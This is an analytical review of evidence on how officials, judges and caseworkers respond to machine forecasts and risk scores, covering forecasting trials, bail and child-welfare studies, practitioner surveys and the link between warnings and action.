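Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot in which people in teams of three forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market, between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had access to a language model, either GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro or one of two small models. After the pilot, Ming grouped the people with AI access by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

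| Forecasters | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who scored 3.8. They were also more curious, humbler about their own views and better at seeing other perspectives. The average for all 42 people with AI access was about 13.6, only slightly better than for people without it and far worse than for the models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess would have scored better if they had always answered 50%.

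Groups of nine are too small to support firm conclusions, especially since members of the same team influenced each other and Ming defined the groups after watching them work. The personality differences are also implausibly large for a psychological study (up to *d* = 4.1). Ming presents the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger trial. The poor overall average is at least consistent with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that when a machine is more accurate than people, involving people tends to make the results less accurate.

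### Whether people still add accuracy

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the value of human revision may be temporary. They compare forecasting with chess, where they say humans were stronger than computers until 1994, human help mattered for about ten years, and computers were much stronger after 2004. Astral Codex Ten argues that machines have already caught up with the best human forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks parity is likely on its benchmark. That would be earlier than forecasters had expected. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

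*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the group already knows. On SAGE, the statistical model and the combined human forecasts were about equally accurate, but their scores across questions had a correlation of only 0.3.

The formula for combining forecasts shows how these positions differ. Adding a human's estimate to the machine's improves the combined forecast if the correlation between their errors is below the machine's typical error divided by the human's. When the two are equally accurate, that ratio is 1, so almost any independent information helps. With the errors of 20 and 10 points used earlier, the limit is 0.5, and if the machine's error falls to 5, it is 0.25. Human input can therefore still help after a machine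 becomes as accurate as the human, but the human's errors must be less correlated with the machine's as the machine improves further. Officials may be able to contribute in this way because they may have a report that no machine has read, whereas both players in chess see the whole board.

This supports combining the forecaster's estimate with the machine's more strongly than it supports letting her revise the machine's forecast as she sees fit. Revising helps only if she can judge how much her information is worth on each question, and most people in these trials were not good at that. None of the trials gave the best human forecasters a system as accurate as themselves, so whether they could do it is unknown.

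### Forecasters and officials

SAGE's users had several advantages over officials. They chose questions they felt they knew about, could revise their forecasts as often as they liked, and were scored against outcomes that someone else had defined in advance. A leaderboard showed their rank, and the organisers removed people who wrote poor justifications. An official usually has to answer whatever questions a crisis raises, and may never learn whether a forecast of 30% was a good one.

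Officials also have different incentives from SAGE users. A SAGE user who adopted the model's number and scored well could win up to $200, regardless of where the number came from. An official who copies the machine seems to add nothing, which *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* describes as a reason to override it. She may also fear having to explain, if the forecast fails, why she trusted a machine over her own embassy.

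Officials with access to secret reporting could improve a machine's forecasts more than the people on SAGE and in the assistant trial did. Those participants worked mostly from public information, much of which a current language model can find faster.

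## Risk scores in daily use in courts and welfare agencies

Judges and child protection workers in parts of the United States have for years used machine-generated risk scores, which are statistical forecasts of whether a person or family will have a particular bad outcome. These officials work under pressures that the experiments lacked. A judge who releases someone dangerous may have to answer for it at the next election, and a social worker who dismisses a report may leave a child in danger.

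### How a risk score works

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which calls to its child abuse hotline to investigate. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports and 800 kinds of administrative data, such as earlier reports about a family. They looked for the factors that best predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home or receive another report. Software turns the predicted probabilities into a score from 1 to 20, and staff see the highest score for any child in the report. The county later stopped predicting further reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

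An outcome can be unlikely even when the risk score is high. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report that in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses the same scale, the chance of removal within two years is 35% at the top score of 20 and less than 5% at scores below 9.

### Inferring reliance from records

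Agencies seldom record what an official thought before seeing a score, so researchers can't compute the weight of advice. Many researchers instead use the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The judges rejected 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain a defendant before trial and 12% of those to release one.

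A low override rate does not necessarily show that judges relied heavily on the algorithm. It recommended release in about 84% of cases, so a judge who released everyone without reading the recommendations would have overridden only 16% of them.

Comparing defendants just on either side of a cut-off gives a better idea of a score's influence. Where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. These defendants pose similar risks, so the recommendation probably caused most of the fall, changing the decision for about one in seven of them. Its influence could differ in clearer cases.

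Researchers can also compare decisions before and after an agency adopts a tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) did this for the Allegheny hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff investigated about 45% of the reports on which they had a choice, both before and after the tool arrived in August 2016. But the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those the model rated most dangerous. Other changes during the same period can distort such a comparison, although the researchers found no sign of any.

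### Caseworkers in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues could observe reliance more directly, because Douglas County filmed its caseworkers' meetings soon after introducing its tool. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports of maltreatment, which teams discussed for about 12 minutes each. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Teams with access reviewed the family's history and the new report and formed a view before looking at the score and making a final decision.

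The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team was about to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information, but decided to investigate after seeing a score of 16.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). This is weaker evidence than the recordings, because it measures how closely decisions agreed with the scores rather than how much the scores influenced them. The estimate is also imprecise. If one family scored 10 points higher than another, its odds of being investigated could be anywhere from 63% lower to 79% higher (95% confidence interval).

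When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained why the tool must be wrong. They said it relied too much on a family's past and could miss a recent crisis, such as a divorce that had led a parent to drink. They suspected that it exaggerated certain risk factors, including alcohol. They also mentioned information the tool could not have, such as which parent a child was staying with or how far to trust the person who had made the report.

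Some of these objections were right, since the tool did not use the contents of the new report, but others were guesses. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although this tool ignored them, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team's own view. But they found no objection in principle to using an algorithm, and caseworkers did not seem to see it as a threat to their authority.

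Scores in the middle of the range also frustrated caseworkers, one of whom described a 12 as "a very neutral number". The screen displayed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams discussed only the score. If they had agreed to investigate whenever that chance exceeded, say, 10%, they could have used a middling score to decide whether to investigate. Without a similar threshold for action, an official could dismiss a 40% forecast of a border closure as neutral, even if she had previously put the chance at only 10%.

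Caseworkers may have been less willing to change their minds because they saw the score after arguing for a decision, and people may want to defend a decision they have just argued for. The county did not test showing the score first. If caseworkers were defending their decisions, that is another reason to combine officials' estimates with the machine's by formula instead of asking officials to revise their own.

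### Better decisions without closer adherence

A score can be useful even when staff don't follow it more closely. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Access to the scores reduced children's hospital visits for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%. Teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often, so a study that measured only whether high scores led to investigations would not have detected the benefit.

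Grimon and Mills think the score saved caseworkers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the algorithm left out. When teams had access to the score, they focused more in their notes on custody, the other children in the report and what was new in the latest call.

The true benefit may be smaller than the estimate. Teams investigated about 30% of reports. If the tool helped only by changing which children they chose, at least 6 in every 100 children must have been investigated because of the tool and spared an injury as a result. That would be about a fifth of all investigations, a large share for a tool that staff were free to ignore. Better notes may also have helped the investigators.

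These caseworkers had helped design the tool and knew what information it used, which could explain why they gained more from it than the teams in Douglas County seem to have. Eiermann and colleagues cite a larger trial there, in which access to scores made caseworkers only slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

### When the hotline displayed the wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied how staff in Allegheny County responded to wrong scores caused by a software fault. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score sometimes differed, usually slightly, from the one the model should have produced. If a child's score for removal from home was 18 or more, the screen marked the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

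Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They also seemed to compensate when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

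Staff may have done this without noticing the errors. They could hear the call and look up the correct records, so they had reasons to investigate an underrated family whatever score the screen displayed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new employees who had always used it might do worse. An official who reads about a border crisis only in a forecasting system's summary would have no such independent information, so a mistake in the system's research could affect both the forecast and her understanding of the crisis.

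The average response can also hide large differences between employees. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than junior ones to investigate reports with the same score.

### Whether judges' overrides were accurate

A judge can reduce misconduct by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court date or been arrested again.

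Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random among the judges working a given shift. The researchers could therefore use the cases of judges who released almost everyone to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points). Misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been if the algorithm had decided whom to release, an increase of about 15%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted offences by their cost to society.

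They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random. This is much less certain, because the standard error of 14.1 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 97%. The claim depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The 14.7% figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the judges' choices may have been no worse than random ones.

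About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared a group of better judges with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

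The comparison is rough because the "better" group included every judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did worse too. But differences in skill between judges persisted. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point further above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was about 0.7 points further above it in the second half.

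Most judges had little private information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. Hotline staff, by contrast, had the caller's account and could search the records. An official with a secret report about border guards may be in a better position than the judges, if she can tell how much the report matters.

### Goals other than accuracy

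The law allowed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could treat a less accurate decision as a worse one. Sentencing is different, because judges also consider how much punishment someone deserves. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing from the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison.

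The judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, but the scores still had an effect. Offenders who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders covered by the scores with others, before and after the scores were introduced. They found no change in the overall use of imprisonment or the average sentence for nonviolent offenders, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

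One reason was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, whom the algorithm rated as high-risk. The scores increased young offenders' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but would have increased it by 15 if judges had fully followed them. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac interpret such systematic deviations as a sign that judges had other objectives.

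A judge may fully accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be wrong. Giving a shorter one for that reason is not algorithm aversion. Case records contain the decision but not the judge's own estimate of the risk, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the judge disbelieved the forecast or disagreed about what to do. In laboratory experiments, they can tell the difference by asking participants for a probability.

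Field studies are better at revealing the effects of blame. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. The only change that Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders authorised was longer sentences for those with high scores, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have protected judges from criticism for leniency.

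Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. In *Who decides?*, an article for the bank, McKay (2025) explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. A recommendation can therefore change officials' decisions without changing their beliefs about risk, if it makes them less likely to be blamed.

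*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, so public scrutiny did not make the judges use the algorithm better.

### Combining, ignoring and deferring

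Interviews can reveal some of the reasons for officials' choices that records leave out. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked front-line public servants how they used algorithmic tools. They most often combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". They ignored it less often and rarely deferred to it. Their choice seemed to depend on their view of human judgement and on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it, could modify it and found that it matched their expectations.

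These answers are consistent with what staff did at the Allegheny hotline, but people may not realise or admit that they defer to a machine. People who combine an algorithm's advice with their own judgment can also still rely on the algorithm too much or too little. The bail judges considered both the algorithm's recommendation and their own impressions, and most made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone.

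Records from immigration detention suggest that deference to risk tools can be common in some agencies. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that after the risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain people. Habit could explain this, but so could pressure from supervisors, who also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Manual checks by employees also failed to prevent wrongful accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

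Staff can also change a score to get the result they want and then follow it, which would be recorded as compliance in an override rate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a two-year study of a child welfare agency where a score for children's mental health needs affected how much foster parents were paid. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the scores to raise the payments.

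### Frequent cases and rare warnings

The bail judges handled an average of about 610 cases each in less than three and a half years. An official who received 20 forecasts of border closures a year would need about 30 years to see as many. Frequent cases also give a risk score a clear meaning, because researchers can check what happened to thousands of families with the same score.

Even for frequent cases, judges get incomplete feedback. They learn whether the people they released were arrested again, but not what the people they detained would have done. Most judges had not learned from this feedback to override the algorithm well, and those with more years of experience were not significantly better at it.

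An official may have more information that the system lacks, as the hotline staff did, but she will have far fewer chances than a judge to find out whether her changes help. Her office could find out sooner by scoring all its staff's changes together. If 20 officials each changed 20 forecasts a year, the office would have 400 cases after one year. That is enough to begin testing whether overrides improve accuracy overall, but 20 cases per official are too few to judge each one.

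## What officials and forecasters say about forecasts in government

Courts and child protection agencies keep records that show what officials did after seeing a risk score. Comparable records are scarce for forecasts of wars, epidemics and elections. Most evidence on how governments use these forecasts comes from surveys of officials or from forecasters' descriptions of their clients.

### Where security practitioners would use AI

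*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former under secretaries.

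| Topic | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government functions that would gain most from AI | Everyone | Cybersecurity and defence | 78% |
| | | Intelligence analysis and early warning | 73% |
| Best military opportunities for AI | Everyone | Cyber defence and network resilience | 73% |
| | | Intelligence analysis and predictive threat assessment | 61% |
| Limits on AI | Everyone | Only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
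| | | AI should not start military actions that could escalate | 70% |
| | | AI should not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| Top three risks of AI in nuclear systems | 42 people | Erroneous or ambiguous AI output | 62% |
| | | Automation bias under time pressure | 62% |

Most respondents, then, wanted machines to help warn them but wanted people to make the gravest decisions. The published questions did not cover how much weight respondents would give a machine's forecast, or whether they would give more to a human analyst's, so the answers can't show algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation.

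The wording also makes support for machine forecasts hard to isolate. "Intelligence analysis and early warning" was a single option, so someone who only wanted software to summarise intercepted messages would have chosen it too. In their written comments, a large majority of respondents praised AI's ability to process large amounts of data quickly, but only a moderate number mentioned warning or anticipation.

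The nuclear questions have a similar problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the first risk as erroneous "strategic warning" in one place and erroneous "recommendations" in another, which are different things. The 62% also represents only about 26 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

The institute recruited respondents through professional networks rather than at random, sending 350 invitations, so the survey probably overrepresents people who already cared about AI risks. The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey. It has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. These facts don't make the answers false, but the percentages describe the 111 respondents better than American security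 officials in general.

Respondents disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level ability in every field: 39% were confident, 39% were sceptical and 5% were very confident. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but the figures do not support that.

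Among the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. That is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the full sample.

In written comments, which may be more useful than these percentages, several respondents said the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on suppliers' claims. If they are right, officials lack the information they need to judge how much to rely on these systems, whatever their attitude to machines.

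Earlier surveys of American officials are less relevant to forecasting. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed a representative sample of 690 local officials. The officials supported self-driving vehicles more than autonomous surgery. Those who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic were more favourable to self-driving vehicles, but this does not show that using the apps changed anyone's mind.

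*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Local policymakers expressed concern, optimism and uncertainty about AI.

### Government forecasting before language models

Governments tried probabilistic forecasting long before they could buy it from AI companies. In 2010, years before the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA began a tournament that made talented amateur forecasters famous. A leaked claim that the best of them had beaten intelligence analysts by 30% greatly improved their reputation.

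IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) traces that claim to an unpublished study that found a 35% gap between the amateurs and the analysts. The study used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. With comparable methods, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. Misha Yagudin, who wrote the article with Gavin Leech, helps run a forecasting group. The two therefore have some interest in a larger figure, which makes their correction more credible.

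Government analysts have sometimes done better than outside forecasters. American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. In the Covid pandemic, outside forecasters did better. An anonymous Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings, while many public health experts were playing down the threat.

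These comparisons measure accuracy and don't show whether any official acted on the forecasts. Both the British government and American intelligence ran internal forecasting markets, in which staff could bet on future events. Both have since closed, according to *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by the executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy. He gives no dates or reasons. The closures suggest that nobody who controlled a budget thought the markets essential, but an office might also close a useful service to save money or because its sponsor had left.

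The same essay is by a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, who asked dozens of policy officials about reports from large forecasting projects. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others had never heard of the platforms. These conversations were informal and are recalled by someone who competes with those projects for funding, but they are more direct evidence about readership than the projects usually publish.

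RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probabilities and written rationales from a crowd of trained forecasters to inform policy decisions (RAND, 2025). In its brochure, RAND says it aims to make the initiative the world's leading enterprise of this kind on policy questions, but does not identify any official who used a forecast or any decision that changed as a result.

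### The dispute over influence

In 2026 this thin record led to an argument among forecasters. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an essay by a former top-ranked player on the forecasting site Manifold, addressed donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. He estimated that these donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without a tangible result. By contrast, he wrote that he could point to lives saved from malaria and hens freed from cages.

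The $100 million is a rough figure. A member of the Swift Centre replied that the centre had never received the millions the essay attributed to it, and the author agreed to correct this. But his main argument depends more on the absence of public successes than on the exact sum.

The lack of a confirmed public example is weaker evidence against influence if successes tend to stay secret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasting has substantially influenced governments. If real influence would have produced a confirmed public example 60% of the time, the lack of one should reduce that estimate to about 29%. If secrecy means it would have produced one only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

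The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute defended it in a reply under the essay, saying that it had advised senior American national security officials, informed research at British and American agencies, and influenced AI companies' policies on developing more capable models. The chief executive added that the institute could not publish most of the details. This may well be true, since security officials seldom allow consultants to describe their advice. But an organisation with little influence could give the same answer, so the reply is weak evidence for outsiders who can't inspect the cases.

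He also listed public cases:

- The institute completed commissioned research to inform grants by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.
- In a separate tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and found that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The funder told the institute that this had played a role in its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks.
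- The International AI Safety Report, Stanford's AI Index and RAND reports have cited the institute's work.
- The institute has given presentations to, or remains in contact with, the US Congressional Budget Office, the American government's AI testing centre and Britain's science department.

The benchmark case is the strongest, because it links a specific forecast to a specific decision and explains how the forecast might have led to the decision. But a donor made that decision, and the forecast was only part of the reason. The citations show that other researchers found the work worth using. A presentation shows that officials were willing to listen, and the institute may have changed what some of them did next. But the public list does not include a government decision that would have been different without a forecast.

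The chief executive conceded that forecasting had had far less impact than he had hoped. He also argued that, to be fair, it should be compared with think tanks and providers of public data, whose influence is just as diffuse. This is a good objection to comparing forecasting with malaria nets, but it does not show that forecasting has more influence than other research a donor could fund.

### Questions nobody asked

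In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by contrast, the former Treasury adviser thinks forecasting can help governments and blames the way forecasters supply it. He argues that officials often don't know which risks to examine, while forecasters spend weeks perfecting the definition of an event that no minister has asked about. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, had also told him that their users wanted help finding the right question more than they wanted a probability.

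Even a relevant forecast may never reach the minister. According to the essay, if an official puts a raw percentage in a minister's briefing, a senior colleague or the minister's private office will probably send it back as too technical. The forecast then gets no weight, without the minister ever having a chance to trust or distrust it.

He also thinks forecasters care too much about small gains in accuracy. In his view, the benefit comes when two people in a meeting who have both been calling an event "likely" discover that their probabilities are 40 points apart. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, said at a conference panel described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He said well-known experts have little reason to be more precise, because in a scored contest they can at best tie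 and may lose status.

This is a good argument for asking officials for numbers, but accuracy still matters. If two people whose estimates are 40 points apart can't find the cause of their disagreement, they still need their past records to decide how much each should change their estimate. A 2% gain in accuracy rarely matters to that decision, but a large difference does.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Swift Centre says it has worked with AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy. This too is an unverified claim by an interested party. At the Harvard panel, Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said researchers should start with questions that policymakers care about. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether more money should go to platforms and research or to people who work alongside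 officials.

### What officials can report about themselves

Asking officials would not settle whether forecasts influence them. An official may cite a forecast to support a decision she had already made, and sincerely say that it informed her. Another may dismiss a forecast as useless but become more worried after reading it. After an event, people also tend to remember having expected it. An official who raised her estimate of the chance that a border would close from 10% to 34% because of a machine's warning may later recall that she had always thought it would close, without crediting the machine.

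Overconfident officials will also tend to think a forecast told them little they didn't already know. Forecasters are tempted to overstate how much officials learned from a forecast, since their income depends on clients finding them useful.

A better test would record officials' provisional decisions, as well as their probability estimates, before and after they see a forecast. An office could also choose at random which briefings include a forecast, as Douglas County did with risk scores. Neither method would capture every benefit. Like the risk scores that Grimon and Mills studied, a forecast could help officials without making them follow it more closely.

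### Explanations and responsibility

Some practitioners say that in a crisis they need explanations as well as probabilities. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on what Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, found useful during the pandemic. According to Story, Cummings said that some of the most useful material he circulated in government explained what was going on and contained no forecasts. An official facing a new disease wants to know how it spreads and what might stop it, as well as how many cases to expect.

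This is one adviser's view, reported second-hand, but the reasoning is sound. A minister told that hospitals have a 40% chance of running out of beds still doesn't know whether closing schools would help, but might be able to work it out from a correct explanation of how the virus spreads. But a wrong explanation can feel just as useful, and the experiments on rationales found that language models can make people agree with wrong answers by explaining them. One safeguard is to compare what each explanation predicts with what happens. If one implies that hospital admissions will double in two weeks and another that they will level off, officials can soon see which did better.

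Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, was also on the Harvard panel. She wanted to use predictive tools up to the point of decision, but insisted on "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made." Most of the practitioners in the 2026 survey would probably agree, given their answers about nuclear weapons.

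Kayyem's rule determines who must answer for a decision, but not how much that person should rely on the forecast. A commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds remains formally responsible, though he has exercised little judgement. According to the foreword to the practitioner survey, the United States keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions while adding it to the systems that detect and warn of attacks. A president could therefore make the final decision alone, yet base it on a machine's warning. To exercise meaningful judgement, the president would need time to question the warning and independent evidence to check it against.

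### Government customers of AI forecasting firms

As of late 2026, there is very little public evidence that governments use language-model forecasters. The clearest example is Mantic's work for the British government, which The Straits Times mentions in half a sentence of an agency report based largely on interviews with company founders. The article does not identify the department, the questions or what officials did with the answers, so it is evidence that the government has been a customer, but not that a forecast affected policy.

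Other buyers seem to be ahead of governments. A co-founder of Preseen told the same reporters that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, because they can act at once on anything that might make money. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future before assigning probabilities. If they do this well, it could help with the complaint that officials don't know what to ask, but Shevlane's company sells this kind of product.

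The Forecasting Research Institute says that senior American national security officials also took an interest when ForecastBench results suggested that AI could soon match the best human forecasters. It has not said whether any of them went on to use an AI forecasting system.

Some of officials' use of machine forecasts probably leaves no public trace. In June 2026 the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum to speed up giving soldiers and intelligence analysts leading AI models, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. An analyst with one of these models can ask it for the chance that a border will close and put the answer into a briefing as her own judgement. No forecasting company would appear in the accounts, and the official who reads the briefing would not know that the number came from a machine.

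## From believing a warning to acting on it

An official can believe a machine's forecast and still do nothing. Experiments on advice mostly end when someone writes down a final estimate, before anyone has to act on it. In government, a warning has to reach someone who can respond to it, and that person has to believe it, put it ahead of other work and act in time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of warnings reach the right official, who believes 80% of those, prioritizes half of the ones she believes and acts on 30% of her priorities. She then acts on just under 10% of all warnings. Believing every warning she received would raise this only to 12%, while acting on 60% of her priorities would raise it to 19%. Greater trust in machines could therefore achieve little if officials don't act on most of the warnings they believe.

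### A warning that the White House believed

In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings of violent conflict but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. In another chapter of the same book, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), they explain that a warning may combine claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what she should do. A forecast that a border has a 40% chance of closing makes only the first kind of claim. Two officials could believe it equally but respond differently because only one knows that her country's medicines arrive across that border.

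*Warning about War* disputes the usual view that warnings fail because leaders are unreceptive and lack political will. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) says that experts often warn too vaguely and do not know what keeps their warnings from leading to decisions. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meyer has put more of the blame on leaders. In *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, he argues that leaders' receptivity matters more than flaws in the analysis, because useful foresight tends to upset existing policies.

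Ikani (2025) points out in *Beyond the Binary* that researchers have mostly studied failures, because successful warnings are less visible and often stay classified. Studying failures can show how warnings fail, but not what share of warnings officials wrongly ignore.

One of Ikani's cases shows that believing a threat is real does not always lead to prompt action. By 2015, American intelligence agencies knew that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network. When an FBI agent phoned the committee that September, the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he worked for the FBI and wrote only a mild memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails the next month.

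The CIA briefed the White House in August. Senior officials accepted the warning and later told a Senate committee that their warnings to Russia had had the desired effect. But the committee concluded that the officials had debated their options without really choosing one. Disbelief had caused some of the earlier delay, but by August it was no longer the obstacle. Even with a more accurate forecast of Russia's behaviour, the officials would still have had to decide how to respond in the middle of an election campaign.

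### The action threshold

Whether a probability is high enough to justify acting depends on what acting costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that preparing for a border closure costs 2 million pounds and would prevent a loss of 100 million if the border closed. Preparing costs 2 million whatever happens. Doing nothing costs 100 million multiplied by the probability of closure, on average. Preparing is therefore cheaper whenever that probability is above 2%. In general,

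action threshold = cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

Suppose a well-calibrated system gives an 8% chance of closure. Doing nothing would cost 8 million on average, so preparing saves 6 million. An official who started at 1% can reach the right decision by moving only part of the way towards the forecast. If her weight of advice is *w*, her final estimate is 1% + 7*w*%, which exceeds the 2% break-even point when *w* is above one seventh, or about 0.14. The average weights in most of the experiments were well above that.

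This suggests that moderate algorithm aversion often does no harm when preparing is cheap. But if preparing cost 6 million, the threshold would be 6% and she would need a weight above 0.71.

Average weights can also hide how many people ignore advice completely. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants usually left their answer unchanged. If four officials in five ignored the system and the fifth adopted its figure, their average weight would be 0.2, which is above the required 0.14, but only one of the five would prepare.

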